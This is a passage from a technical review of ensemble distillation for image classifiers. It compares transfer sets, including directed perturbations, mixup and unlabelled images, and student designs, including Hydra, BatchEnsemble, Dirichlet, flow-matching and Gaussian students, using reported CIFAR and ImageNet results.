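The random weights make the image move towards some classes and away from others. When the chosen member is confident in class y, the gradient is approximately

g ≈ (1/τ) Σₖ pₖ (wₖ − w_y) (∇zₖ − ∇z_y)

where the sum runs over the other classes and ∇zₖ is the gradient of the logit of class k. Each wrong class counts in proportion to its probability, so a picture of a cat mostly moves towards or away from dog, not truck. In the example above, dog counts about 55 times as much as truck at τ = 1 and less than three times as much at τ = 4. A higher temperature thus also makes the directions more varied.

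The step is tiny if taken literally. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a total distance of 1/255 spread over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR image changes a typical number by about 1/14,000, far less than one level of 8-bit colour. Anyone reimplementing the method should check that the members disagree more on the moved images than on the originals, and tune η if they don't.

Using a single member's gradient saves computation, but it works only if a direction that changes one member's output also changes the others'. Nam and colleagues tested this by computing the directions from an extra network that was not in the ensemble. The members still disagreed more on images moved in these directions than on the originals.

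A variant of the method multiplies η by the chosen member's highest probability at temperature τ, so confident predictions get the largest steps. This is sensible because members differ least where they are confident.

### Why the direction matters

Matching two functions at a point and at a nearby point also makes their slopes between those points similar. The full set of slopes, one for each output and each pixel, is called the Jacobian. Nam and colleagues show that for small random moves ε, the average matching loss contains the term

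−E[ Σₖ (ε·∇Tₖ)(ε·∇Sₖ) / Sₖ ]

where Tₖ and Sₖ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for class k. The term is low when the two probabilities rise and fall together along ε. The student therefore learns how the teacher's output changes around each training image, which the output at the image itself doesn't reveal.

The student could learn the same slopes from Gaussian noise, but very inefficiently. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given gradient, with only about 1/55 of its length, on average, lying along that gradient. A Gaussian step therefore changes the output far less than an equally long step along the gradient. This would explain why noise hardly affected the members' disagreement. In Nam and colleagues' measurements, noise also did little to bring the student's Jacobian closer to the teacher's, whereas the directed steps clearly brought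 it closer.

Perturbations designed only to cause errors can instead make the ensemble's targets too inaccurate. Nam and colleagues replaced the random weights with the true label, so that every step made the right class less likely. On CIFAR-10, this gave an accuracy of 93.32% and an NLL of 0.194, both worse than plain distillation on unperturbed images (93.98% and 0.188). The members probably disagreed on the perturbed images, but their answers were often wrong, and a student gains little from copying wrong answers near the training images. With random weights, roughly half of the steps make the right class more likely, so the targets stay more accurate.

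### Results on unaltered test images

The table gives Nam and colleagues' main results for ensembles of four. They fitted a calibration temperature to every model before evaluating it, so the differences between models don't come only from average confidence. The networks are ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and WideResNet-28x10 on CIFAR-100.

| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 DEE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL | CIFAR-100 DEE |
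|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student without distillation | 93.37% | 0.204 | 1.42 | 80.34% | 0.755 | 1.45 |
| Plain distillation | 93.98% | 0.188 | 2.02 | 80.51% | 0.744 | 1.58 |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.93% | 0.187 | 2.04 | 80.39% | 0.761 | 1.38 |
| With directed steps | 93.89% | 0.181 | 2.49 | 81.88% | 0.674 | 3.30 |
| With confidence-weighted steps | 94.01% | 0.180 | 2.52 | 81.85% | 0.672 | 3.33 |
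| Teacher ensemble | 94.42% | 0.167 | – | 82.52% | 0.661 | – |

On CIFAR-100, the directed steps removed 84% of the NLL gap between the plainly distilled student and the teacher, and about two thirds of the accuracy gap. On CIFAR-10 they removed a third of the NLL gap and left accuracy unchanged. Results were similar for an ensemble of eight on CIFAR-10, where NLL fell from 0.182 to 0.175 and accuracy stayed at about 94.1%. The confidence weighting changed the results by no more than the variation between runs.

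The DEE of 3.30 had a standard deviation of 0.77 over three runs. This spread is large because each extra network lowers an ensemble's NLL by less than the one before, so a small change in NLL corresponds to a large change in DEE. The fall in NLL itself, from 0.744 to 0.674, was more than four times the standard deviation between runs. ECE on CIFAR-100 did not improve (0.021 with plain distillation and 0.026 with directed steps), so most of the gain after scaling must be in refinement rather than calibration.

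The gain may be larger on CIFAR-100 partly because the wider networks probably fit their training images more completely. The difference in temperature may also contribute. On unmoved images, the τ = 1 used for CIFAR-100 hides almost all of the members' disagreement, while the τ = 4 used for CIFAR-10 already exposes some. Training with and without the steps at several temperatures would separate these effects.

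The gain also depends on the task and the student. With a student of half the width on CIFAR-100, directed steps raised accuracy from 78.9% to 80.2% and lowered NLL from 0.804 to 0.742. In a single run on TinyImageNet, a student of the same width gained almost nothing in accuracy (65.9% to 66.0%), and its NLL fell only from 1.432 to 1.408, compared with 1.242 for the teacher.

### Mixed images

Penso and colleagues object that computing a gradient for every batch is slow and makes large ensembles hard to handle. They instead use mixup to blend pairs of training images, and take the targets from the ensemble. The members can then process the whole transfer set once, and the student trains on their stored predictions. For CIFAR-100, they made 300,000 blended images.

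The members probably disagree on the blends because their training constrained their outputs only on unmixed images. If they had been trained with mixup, they would have learned the same targets for such blends, and the advantage would probably shrink.

Penso and colleagues' student is a single ResNet-18 that receives random noise along with the image. Each draw of the noise gives a different set of predictions, so many draws can imitate many members. Training minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the two groups:

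MMD² = (1/M²) Σᵢⱼ [ k(pᵢ, pⱼ) + k(qᵢ, qⱼ) − 2k(pᵢ, qⱼ) ]

Here pᵢ is the list of probabilities that member i gives for a batch of images, qᵢ is the student's list for one draw of the noise, and k measures similarity and is highest when two lists are identical. If the members' outputs vary but the student's output doesn't change with the noise, the second term is too large and the loss stays above zero. But if the members all give the same outputs on the transfer set, a student whose output doesn't change with the noise can reach the minimum. The loss doesn't use true labels, so the student learns only from the members' outputs on the chosen images.

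The next table compares three transfer sets for the same student design and the same ensemble of 120 networks. The last two columns are for CIFAR-100. Agreement is between two draws of the student's noise, except in the ensemble's row, where it is between two members.

| Transfer set | STL-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Agreement | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 65.1% | 92.6% | 68.3% | 97.6% | 9.6% |
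| Validation images | 53.3% | 82.6% | 54.1% | 87.2% | 1.4% |
| Mixed images | 80.9% | 93.7% | 74.6% | 88.2% | 2.1% |
| Ensemble itself | 81.8% | 94.4% | 77.8% | 72.0% | 3.1% |

Mixing images raised accuracy by six percentage points on CIFAR-100 and sixteen on STL-10. Penso and colleagues attribute the gain to the members' greater diversity on mixed images, but the number of images changed too. STL-10 has 4,000 training images after the validation split, from which they made 100,000 mixed images. The STL-10 student's agreement was 97.2% whichever transfer set it was trained on, so the extra accuracy there can't come from more varied predictions. It more likely comes from training on the ensemble's output for 25 times as many images.

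### Predictions from members that did not train on an image

In Penso and colleagues' other ensemble, every image has 12 networks that never trained on it, which makes it possible to separate diversity from quantity. They distilled this ensemble twice on the same images. One student copied the predictions of all the members, and the other copied only those of the 12 that had not trained on the image.

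On CIFAR-100, the held-out predictions cut the student's ECE from 10.7% to 1.6% and its agreement from 86.4% to 80.4%. Its accuracy rose only from 66.4% to 67.7%. On CIFAR-10, the ECE fell from 4.8% to 0.9% with no change in accuracy. With mixed images, a student of the same ensemble reached 75.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, again with an ECE of 1.6%.

Exposing the members' disagreement therefore seems to have improved calibration, while most of the gain in accuracy came from using more images. Held-out predictions also contain more errors. The 12 networks were right on only 74.5% of the CIFAR-100 images when they had not trained on them, while the full ensemble was right on nearly all of them. If the loss doesn't include the true labels, the student cannot correct those mistakes.

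### Unlabelled and new images

Real images that the members have never seen would avoid the artificial look of blends, and the student doesn't need labels for them. Penso and colleagues tested this with an older method, in which the student outputs a distribution over the members' predictions. On STL-10, adding the data set's large collection of unlabelled images raised accuracy from 73.5% to 80.8%. They also added CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 student, and vice versa. Accuracy hardly changed, and on CIFAR-100 the ECE rose from 14.5% to 21.4%. Extra images seem to help when they resemble those the student will have to classify.

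A simpler explanation for the poor results with validation images in the table is that those sets were a quarter the size of the training sets, with only 1,000 images for STL-10 and 10,000 for each CIFAR data set. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, compared new and old inputs in equal numbers, though they used about 500 records of Boston house prices rather than images. They trained the teachers on 45% of the records, kept another 45% as new inputs for distillation, and tested on the rest.

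| Inputs for distillation | Root-mean-square error | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' training records | 3.23 | 2.63 |
| Mixed training records | 3.59 | 2.80 |
| New records | 2.88 | 2.48 |
| Mixed new records | 3.18 | 2.61 |

New records worked best, and using 40% of them gave a lower error (3.07) than using all the training records. With 20% of the new records, the error rose to 3.86. Mixing made the results worse in both cases, but Park and colleagues made only as many blends as there were training records. Penso and colleagues made several times as many blends as they had images, and 25 times as many for STL-10. The two studies are compatible if each blend is less useful than a real example but engineers can make far more blends. Predicting house prices is a very different task, though, and a blend of two houses may be less informative than a blend of two photographs.

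Park and colleagues also argue theoretically for validation data. If the teacher's and student's outputs vary smoothly, the student's error at a test point is at most its error at the nearest distillation input plus a constant times the distance between them. Distillation inputs should therefore lie where test data are common. This is a reason to prefer real data to unusual blends, but not to prefer validation data to training data, since both come from the same distribution. The case against training data is that the ensemble members agree artificially there, which the smoothness argument doesn't take into account.

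Holding back data for distillation also leaves less for training the teachers. Park and colleagues suggest using additional validation data to choose the split, but in their main house-price experiments they distilled on the training records. For image classifiers, holding back half of a labelled set would usually reduce the ensemble's accuracy too much, but distilling on unlabelled images avoids this problem.

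Students can also be trained on generated images, with mixed results. Penso and colleagues found that students trained only on images from a generative adversarial network did poorly on real ones. Stanton and colleagues added such images to the real CIFAR-100 training set. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, the student became slightly more accurate and matched the teacher more closely. Keeping the real images in the transfer set is probably safer.

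### Conflicting results for directed steps

Penso and colleagues also ran Nam and colleagues' method and found no advantage for directed steps over Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 72.4% with noise, 71.9% with directed steps and 72.3% with confidence weighting. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 90.3%, 89.4% and 89.6%, in the same order.

The CIFAR-10 results do not really conflict. Nam and colleagues also found equal accuracies with noise and with directed steps, and they saw the benefit in NLL, which Penso and colleagues did not report. On CIFAR-100, however, Nam and colleagues found a gain of 1.5 percentage points, whereas Penso and colleagues found a small loss.

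Nam and colleagues used four or eight separately trained networks as teachers, while Penso and colleagues drew 120 from a sampling procedure whose noise preserves some disagreement on the training images. Directed steps add less if the members already disagree. This could matter on CIFAR-10, but it is a weak explanation for CIFAR-100, where the sampled networks also agreed on almost every training image.

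The students and their tuning are a more likely cause. Memory limits restricted Penso and colleagues to a student with at most eight parts for an ensemble of 120, and to a batch size of 32. They tried three learning rates and selected settings by validation accuracy, which does not measure how good the probabilities are. Their CIFAR-10 students also did surprisingly badly. Both groups' teacher ensembles had a test accuracy of 94.4%, but Nam and colleagues' perturbed students reached 93.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, while Penso and colleagues' reached about 90% with standard deviations of 1.5 to 2.7 points. Variation this large can easily hide the effect of a small change to the inputs.

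Their comparison is thus weak evidence that the direction doesn't matter, but it suggests that the method is hard to tune outside its original setting. It is equally weak evidence that mixed images are better than directed steps, because the students differed in design as well as inputs. A fair test would train the same student on both kinds of input, with the same number of teacher evaluations.

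### What a student can learn from the training images

The training images are still useful despite the collapse of diversity. Plain distillation closed more than half of the accuracy gap between Nam and colleagues' CIFAR-10 student and its teacher.

In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove that a student can in some cases gain nearly all of an ensemble's accuracy from the training images alone. They explain that this is possible because images often contain several features that each identify the class. One can recognise a car by its wheels, headlights or windows, but some photographs show only one of these.

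In their simplest example, each of two classes has two features. Both are visible in 80% of images, and each is the only one visible in 10%. A network quickly learns one feature per class, determined by its random initialisation, and uses it to classify 90% of the training images correctly. These images then contribute almost nothing to the loss. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the network the other feature, so it memorises those images, reaching 100% accuracy on the training set but 90% on new images. Different networks learn different features, so a large enough ensemble covers all of them.

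The ensemble's output on a training image can reflect a feature that the student has not learned. Suppose a car's headlights look slightly like a cat's eyes. A network that recognises cats by their eyes gives this car a small positive logit for cat, whereas a network that relies on another feature does not. To match the ensemble's small logit, the student must therefore learn about eyes, even though it already classifies the car correctly.

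Allen-Zhu and Li prove this for two-layer convolutional networks with many classes. If a fraction μ of the images shows only one main feature, a single network's test error is about μ/2, while the ensemble and its student both get below μ/1000. The proof softens the logits and caps large ones, which has much the same effect as a high τ. Without softening, the traces would be too small to influence the student. The theorem therefore supports tuning τ before changing the images. It covers only accuracy, not whether the student's probabilities are good or whether the student reproduces the members' disagreement.

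They also distilled ensembles of ten on the training images, with τ tuned and with the usual random crops and flips. These are their CIFAR-100 accuracies, where the second number in a network's name is its width:

| Network | One network | Ensemble of ten | Student of the ensemble | Student of one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 79.0% | 78.1% |
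| ResNet-16-10 | 80.0% | 83.2% | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 83.6% |

The students gained between 40% and 84% of the ensemble's advantage. But a student of a single network, with the same design as its teacher, also got most of that gain (last column), nearly nine tenths of it for ResNet-28-10. Allen-Zhu and Li explain this as a hidden ensemble of two, since the student combines the features it would have learned on its own with those of its teacher. Whatever the explanation, higher accuracy after distillation doesn't prove that a student has learned from the members' disagreement. An engineer can check by distilling a single member into the same student and comparing the results.

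### Copying the teacher and classifying well

Stanton and colleagues distinguish a student's accuracy from its fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match the teacher's on new images. They measure fidelity by how often the two models choose the same class and by the KL divergence between their probabilities. When a ResNet-56 learned from another ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, adding generated images raised fidelity but lowered accuracy. Without those images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if it does not copy the teacher exactly.

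When the teacher is an ensemble, copying it more closely usually helps the student, because the ensemble is more accurate. But the inputs that give the highest fidelity to the teacher may not give the highest accuracy. Stanton and colleagues split part of CIFAR-100 into two sets, trained the teachers on one, and distilled on either set or both. Distilling on both worked best. Used alone, the teachers' training images gave higher accuracy, while the reserved images gave higher fidelity.

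This is probably because the teachers are almost always right on their training images, so a student that copies them there also learns the true labels, whereas on reserved images it copies their errors too. The same trade-off would explain why held-out predictions improved ECE much more than accuracy in Penso and colleagues' experiments. It also suggests keeping a loss on the true labels whenever the transfer set contains new or altered images, as Nam and colleagues do.

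Better inputs can't remove the whole difference between teacher and student. Stanton and colleagues found that a small LeNet-5 student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test digits when it had enough images to learn from, but a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 fell far short of this. They conclude that a key cause is difficulty in optimisation, meaning that the student fails to match the teacher even on the transfer set. Using a larger student made very little difference. An engineer should therefore check the matching loss on the transfer set as well as on new images. If it is still high on the transfer set, longer training or a different learning rate may help more than different images.

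Fidelity scores also need a control, because two accurate networks agree on many images even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues train a second student on an independent teacher and measure how well it matches the first teacher. The first student shows evidence of copying only if it matches the first teacher better than the second student does. The weak link between fidelity and performance may not be specific to images, since *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports no statistically significant correlation between the two in language models.

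### Which images to try first

If tens of thousands of unlabelled images from the same source are available, adding them to the training images is the most promising option. Otherwise, mixed images are the easiest to try, because the ensemble's predictions can be stored and reused. Stanton and colleagues found that mixup was among their best augmentations for accuracy, and that mixup with a temperature of τ = 4 was the best for fidelity, so it makes sense to choose the temperature and the images together.

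Directed steps are worth the extra computation when the ensemble is small, the student has a part for each member, and good probabilities matter more than accuracy. The extra computation for each batch is one gradient through a member and a fresh run of all the members. Gaussian noise is a useful control, since a gain that also appears with noise doesn't come from the direction of the steps.

A validation set of a few thousand images is usually too small to be the transfer set and is more useful for choosing between other candidate sets. If the student trains on those images, the engineer needs different ones to fit the student's calibration temperature.

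## Choosing a student that can hold the ensemble's diversity

A transfer set on which the members disagree is useful only if the student can represent their disagreement. A student with one output per image can't. Suppose it outputs the probabilities q, and the engineer trains it to match all M members at once. The average loss splits into two parts:

(1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ q) = KL(p̄ ‖ q) + JSD

The JSD depends only on the members, so the student can lower the loss only by moving q towards their average, p̄. Training on every member therefore has the same optimum as training on the average, and neither preserves any of the members' disagreement.

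Whether the student needs to reproduce the members' disagreement as well as their average prediction depends on what it is for. Suppose every member gives a blurred picture 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog. Suppose also that, on a picture of a fox, half the members confidently predict cat and the other half confidently predict dog. A student that perfectly matches the average outputs 0.5 for each class on both pictures. The members' JSD is 0 on the blurred picture and 0.69 on the fox, and only the second value suggests that the picture is unlike the training data.

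*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) tested how useful this information is for telling CIFAR-100 test images from photographs of unfamiliar scenes, using 100 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100. The AUROC, which is the chance that a random unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, was 82.4% with the entropy of the average prediction and 88.4% with the JSD. A student trained on the average prediction reached only 73.8%, slightly below a single ordinary network at 75.6%. With CIFAR-10 networks, the entropy and the JSD did equally well, at about 94%. A student trained on the average may therefore be enough for classifying familiar images, but it is a poor choice when the ensemble must also flag unfamiliar ones.

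### One head for each member

*Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) gives the student several outputs. A shared stack of layers, the body, processes the image once, and a small head for each ensemble member turns the body's features into probabilities. Each head learns to copy its own member, so this is one-to-one distillation.

The shared body limits what the heads can represent. In a small ResNet, the body outputs 64 numbers, from which 50 linear heads compute 500 logits for ten classes. Each head gives the same output for any two images that produce the same 64 numbers. If one ensemble member recognises cars by their wheels and another by their windows, the body has to detect both. Giving each head some layers of its own relaxes this limit but adds computation.

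On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues distilled an ensemble of 50 ResNet-20 networks into Hydra, a student whose heads each had their own residual block. Hydra had 29% of the ensemble's parameters and used 13% of its computation, compared with 2% of each for a single network. Its accuracy was 89.9%, against 89.3% for a student trained on the ensemble's average prediction and 92.3% for the ensemble. NLL improved more clearly, from 0.360 for the student trained on the average to 0.318 for Hydra, but the ensemble's was 0.239. Hydra kept only about 7% of the ensemble's disagreement, with a JSD of 0.007 between its heads compared with 0.106 for the ensemble.

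The training procedure probably contributed to this loss. Tran and colleagues first train one head on the ensemble's average until it converges, then copy it to make the other heads and train each head to match a different member. They found that this helped the student converge. But the heads start out identical, so only differences between their targets can separate them, and the targets hardly differ on training images that all the members have fitted. Hydra may therefore benefit from a better transfer set at least as much as from larger heads.

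### Shared weights with a small change for each member

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, share weights throughout the network. In each layer, member m uses the weight matrix

Wₘ = W ∘ (rₘ sₘᵀ)

where all the members share W, the vectors rₘ and sₘ belong to member m, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. The weight from input b to output a is W(a,b) · rₘ(a) · sₘ(b), so each member simply rescales the layer's inputs and outputs. The matrix rₘsₘᵀ has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one another. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four members add 4,096 numbers to the 262,144 shared ones, an increase of 1.6%.

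Wen and colleagues write that BatchEnsemble removes both the memory and the computation bottleneck of ensembles. They are clearly right about memory, but each member still has to process the image with its own factors. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2022) timed networks on one graphics card in *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation*. A single network took 0.107 milliseconds per image, a BatchEnsemble with four members running in parallel took 0.288, and an ordinary ensemble of four took 0.390.

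There is also doubt about whether BatchEnsemble's members differ at all. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from scratch, with labels and no teacher. The dropout row combines several runs of one network with dropout left on.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 0.034 | – |
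| Dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.007 | 0.037 |

BatchEnsemble performed almost exactly like a single network, and its members differed from one another much less than repeated runs with dropout did. On pictures of house numbers, which none of the methods had trained on, its JSD was only 0.010, compared with 0.277 for the deep ensemble. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, four BatchEnsemble members almost never disagreed and had nearly parallel weight vectors.

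Zamyatin and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. Dividing the weights of one BatchEnsemble member by those of another, entry by entry, must give a matrix of rank one. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, the four ratios q must satisfy q₁₁q₂₂ = q₁₂q₂₁. Independently trained weights would satisfy this only by coincidence. The weights available to BatchEnsemble therefore have measure zero among those available to a deep ensemble, so weights drawn from any continuous distribution have zero probability of being among them.

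This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a set of measure zero can still contain very different networks. Suppose that r and s contain only zeros and ones, and that each of four members switches on its own quarter of the filters in every layer. The members then share no active weights, so they are four independent networks, each a quarter as wide as the original. BatchEnsemble can therefore represent diverse members if each is narrower. The experiments suggest that ordinary training doesn't find such solutions, probably because all the members learn the same labels and nothing rewards them for differing.

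Zamyatin and colleagues also caution that their networks were smaller than those of Wen and colleagues and trained for only 75 epochs, compared with 250 to 375. They attribute Wen and colleagues' better results largely to these differences. They did not measure whether larger BatchEnsembles trained for longer become more diverse.

### What distilled BatchEnsembles gain

The students in the 2021 experiments with directed steps were BatchEnsembles, and on CIFAR-100 they matched the NLL of about 3.3 independent networks. This doesn't have to conflict with the 2026 result. In distillation, each member has its own teacher, so the targets can push the members apart. A good NLL also doesn't prove that the members moved apart, because NLL can improve when every member predicts better.

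Nam and colleagues' 2022 paper contains evidence for both explanations. They distilled two teachers into a BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-100 and measured the error along a straight line between the two members' weights. The error rose between the endpoints, so the members had settled in separate regions of low loss and could not have been nearly identical.

They then designed a student that avoids such separation. All the factors r and s start at 1, and weight decay pulls them back towards 1 instead of 0. Each member still copies its own teacher, but the members stay in one region of low loss. After training, the engineer averages their factors to get a single network with the weights

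W ∘ (1/M) Σₘ rₘ sₘᵀ

This network needs only one run per image, but it has one output, so it can't represent disagreement among the several teachers it learned from.

Nam and colleagues also move each training image in the direction that increases the KL divergence between two teachers while reducing the divergence between the matching members of the student. The student therefore trains on images where it most underestimates the teachers' disagreement. The table shows their CIFAR-100 results with four WRN-28-4 networks as teachers and students of the same design. "Scaled" marks results after they fitted a calibration temperature.

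| Student | Accuracy | ECE | Scaled ECE | NLL | Scaled NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the teachers | 79.1% | 0.130 | 0.046 | 1.038 | 0.861 |
| BatchEnsemble | 78.9% | 0.130 | 0.043 | 1.035 | 0.863 |
| Weight-averaged | 79.5% | 0.124 | 0.046 | 0.993 | 0.837 |
| BatchEnsemble, moved images | 79.6% | 0.066 | 0.042 | 0.818 | 0.798 |
| Weight-averaged, moved images | 80.0% | 0.067 | 0.041 | 0.792 | 0.772 |

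On unmoved images, a BatchEnsemble with four members was no better than one network trained on the average, although it took almost three times as long to run. Moving the images lowered the BatchEnsemble's scaled NLL by 0.065. The weight-averaged student did better still, even though it had no differing predictions to average. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore seems to come from what the student learns during training, and little from combining different predictions afterwards.

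The direction in which images were moved mattered a lot. With the weight-averaged student, moving images only to increase the teachers' disagreement gave a scaled NLL of 0.819, while also taking the student into account gave 0.772. The confidence-weighted steps from 2021 gave 0.840, no better than leaving the images unmoved. These steps had worked very well on the same data with the much wider WRN-28-10, so their benefit appears to depend on the network.

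### A distribution over predictions

One-to-one students get larger as members are added to the ensemble, because each member needs its own head or factors. Distribution distillation instead treats the members' predictions as samples from a distribution and trains one network to output that distribution. The engineer can then draw as many simulated members from it as needed. The noise-driven student of Penso and colleagues works similarly, but without a formula for the distribution.

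Malinin and colleagues use the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per class. The student computes these parameters from its logits:

α_c = exp(z_c), α₀ = Σ_c α_c

The average prediction is α_c/α₀, which is the softmax of the logits. The sum α₀ determines how closely the samples cluster around that average. With parameters of 8 for cat and 2 for dog, the probability of cat has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.12. With parameters of 0.8 and 0.2, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 0.28. Adding a constant to every logit changes α₀ but not the average, so an ordinary classifier's output layer can also encode this spread.

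But α₀ is a single number for all the classes. Suppose every member gives a picture a 0.2 probability of being a truck, and the members disagree only on how to divide the remaining 0.8 between cat and dog. A Dirichlet distribution can't spread out the probabilities for cat and dog without also spreading out the probability for truck. Malinin and colleagues found that their students were systematically more uncertain than the ensemble on unfamiliar images. They suspect that the members' predictions on those images form shapes that a Dirichlet can't match, such as separate clusters or a crescent.

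### Why confident teachers make this hard

With three classes, every possible prediction is a point in a triangle whose corners represent complete certainty. For any number of classes, the equivalent shape is called a simplex. On a training image, confident members all lie close to one corner. An untrained student's distribution is concentrated near the middle and barely overlaps with theirs, which makes it difficult for gradient descent to bring the two together. Malinin and colleagues also mix a tiny uniform component into the members' predictions, so that a probability rounded to zero can't make the loss infinite.

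Malinin and colleagues' main remedy is temperature annealing. They start with a distillation temperature τ of 10, which moves the members' predictions towards the middle of the simplex, and also divide the student's logits by τ. On CIFAR-10, they kept τ at 10 for 30 epochs, lowered it steadily to 1 over the next 30, and left it there for the last 30. The student thus learns an easy version of the task before it has to reproduce the members' real predictions. They report that they could not train their image students without annealing.

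On CIFAR-100, the Dirichlet student and a student trained on the ensemble's average prediction both had an error of about 28%. The Dirichlet student had a lower ECE (4.9% against 8.2%) but a higher NLL (1.14 against 1.06). Temperature scaling would probably widen the NLL gap, since the other student had the better NLL despite its worse calibration. The Dirichlet student was better at detecting unfamiliar scenes, with an AUROC of 83.8% against 73.8%. Adding CIFAR-10 images to the transfer set raised its AUROC to 86.5%, close to the ensemble's 88.4%.

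### Proxy targets for many classes

Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, could not get the original method to start converging on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even with annealing. They trace the problem to the classes with tiny probabilities.

Suppose a member gives the right class 0.9999 and divides the rest equally among the other 999, so that each gets about 10⁻⁷. The student starts with every α equal to 1. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient's size is about 1 for the right class's logit and 0.001 for each of the others, so training concentrates on the right class. With the Dirichlet loss, the sizes are 7.5 for the right class and 8.6 for each of the other 999. The wrong classes have such large gradients because the loss includes the logarithm of each one's probability, and the logarithm of 10⁻⁷ is about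 −16. Most of the training signal therefore comes from probabilities that hardly affect the prediction.

Ryabinin and colleagues replace the separate predictions with a proxy, a Dirichlet distribution that has the ensemble's average and roughly its spread. Its parameters are

β₀ = (K − 1) / (2 · D), β_c = β₀ · p̄(c) + 1

where K is the number of classes and D is the average of KL(p̄ ‖ pₘ) over the members. The more the members disagree, the smaller β₀ becomes and the wider the distribution. They then minimise the KL divergence from the student's distribution to the proxy. The order matters, because the divergence in the other direction has the same problem with its gradients.

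The collapse of diversity on training images also affects this method. When the members nearly agree, D is close to zero and β₀ is very large, so the target distribution is tightly concentrated around their average prediction.

On ImageNet, with ten ResNet-50 networks as teachers, the proxy student reached an accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 77.0% for a student trained on the ensemble's average, 75.9% for a single network and 79.0% for the ensemble. It was less successful at recognising pictures of objects outside the ImageNet classes. Using a measure of disagreement, the AUROC was 62.7% for the ensemble, 62.9% for the proxies computed directly from it and 53.2% for the student, where 50% is chance. The Dirichlet form itself lost nothing in this test, so the loss must have occurred in training the student.

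### Flow matching

In 2025, Jonggeon Park, Giung Nam and others proposed a student that can represent distributions of almost any shape. Park and colleagues, a different group, describe how it works while comparing it with their own method. The student learns to turn random noise into logits that look like a member's:

1. Draw a list of random logits h₀ from a normal distribution, and take one member's real logits h₁ for the image.
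2. Pick a random time t between 0 and 1, and compute the point hₜ = t·h₁ + (1 − t)·h₀ on the line between them.
3. Train the student to predict the direction h₁ − h₀ from the image, hₜ and t.

To simulate a member, the engineer starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1 in small steps. Different starting points can lead to different clusters, so this student could represent an ensemble that is split between cat and dog. But simulating each member takes several network evaluations. If all the members have the same logits on a transfer image, every path should end at the same point, however flexible the student is.

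### A Gaussian model of whole members

Park and colleagues' own method, Gaussian distillation, models each member as a function and not just as a point for each image. For a single output, the model is

f(x) = μ(x) + Φ(x)ᵀ z

The student network computes the average output μ(x) and a short list of numbers Φ(x), called factor loadings. The list z contains standard normal numbers, drawn once for each simulated member and reused for every image. If two pictures of foxes have similar loadings, a simulated member that gives one an unusually high output will probably do the same for the other. A Dirichlet student can't represent this correlation because it describes each image separately.

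For a classifier, the logits are μ(x) + L·Z·Φ(x), where Z is a table of normal numbers and L is a matrix that lets the logits of different classes vary together. The covariance of the logits for an image is ‖Φ(x)‖² · LLᵀ, and L is the same for all images. The student can therefore make its members disagree more on one image than on another, but it can't change which classes' logits vary most from image to image. The softmax makes this limitation less serious, because variation in a logit has little effect if the class is very improbable.

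Training alternates between estimating each teacher's z, using its predictions and the current student, and updating the student to fit the teachers better. The result depends on a good starting point. In the house-price experiments, random starts gave worse and more variable students than the starting procedure Park and colleagues designed. Hydra is closely related, since its heads also combine shared features with numbers specific to each member. But Hydra fits those numbers as fixed weights, so it can reproduce only the members it was trained on.

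The next table gives Park and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results with four WRN-28-4 teachers.

| Model | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher ensemble | 81.4% | 0.717 | 1.4% |
| Four separate small networks | 79.3% | 1.041 | 12.9% |
| Hydra | 77.4% | 1.291 | 12.7% |
| Weight-averaged | 79.6% | 1.011 | 13.4% |
| Proxy Dirichlet | 67.6% | 1.236 | 7.4% |
| Flow matching | 64.2% | 1.674 | 11.4% |
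| Gaussian | 79.7% | 0.897 | 9.5% |

The Gaussian student had the best accuracy and NLL of all the students, and it also seems to have kept useful disagreement. In a separate test with networks trained on CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues used disagreement to detect unfamiliar pictures. When these were pictures of house numbers, the AUROC was 94.0% for the teachers, 93.6% for the Gaussian student and 71.8% for Hydra. When they came from CIFAR-100, the scores were 86.0%, 83.6% and 66.4% respectively, and the proxy Dirichlet student did slightly better than the Gaussian one, at 84.3%.

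### How far to trust the comparison

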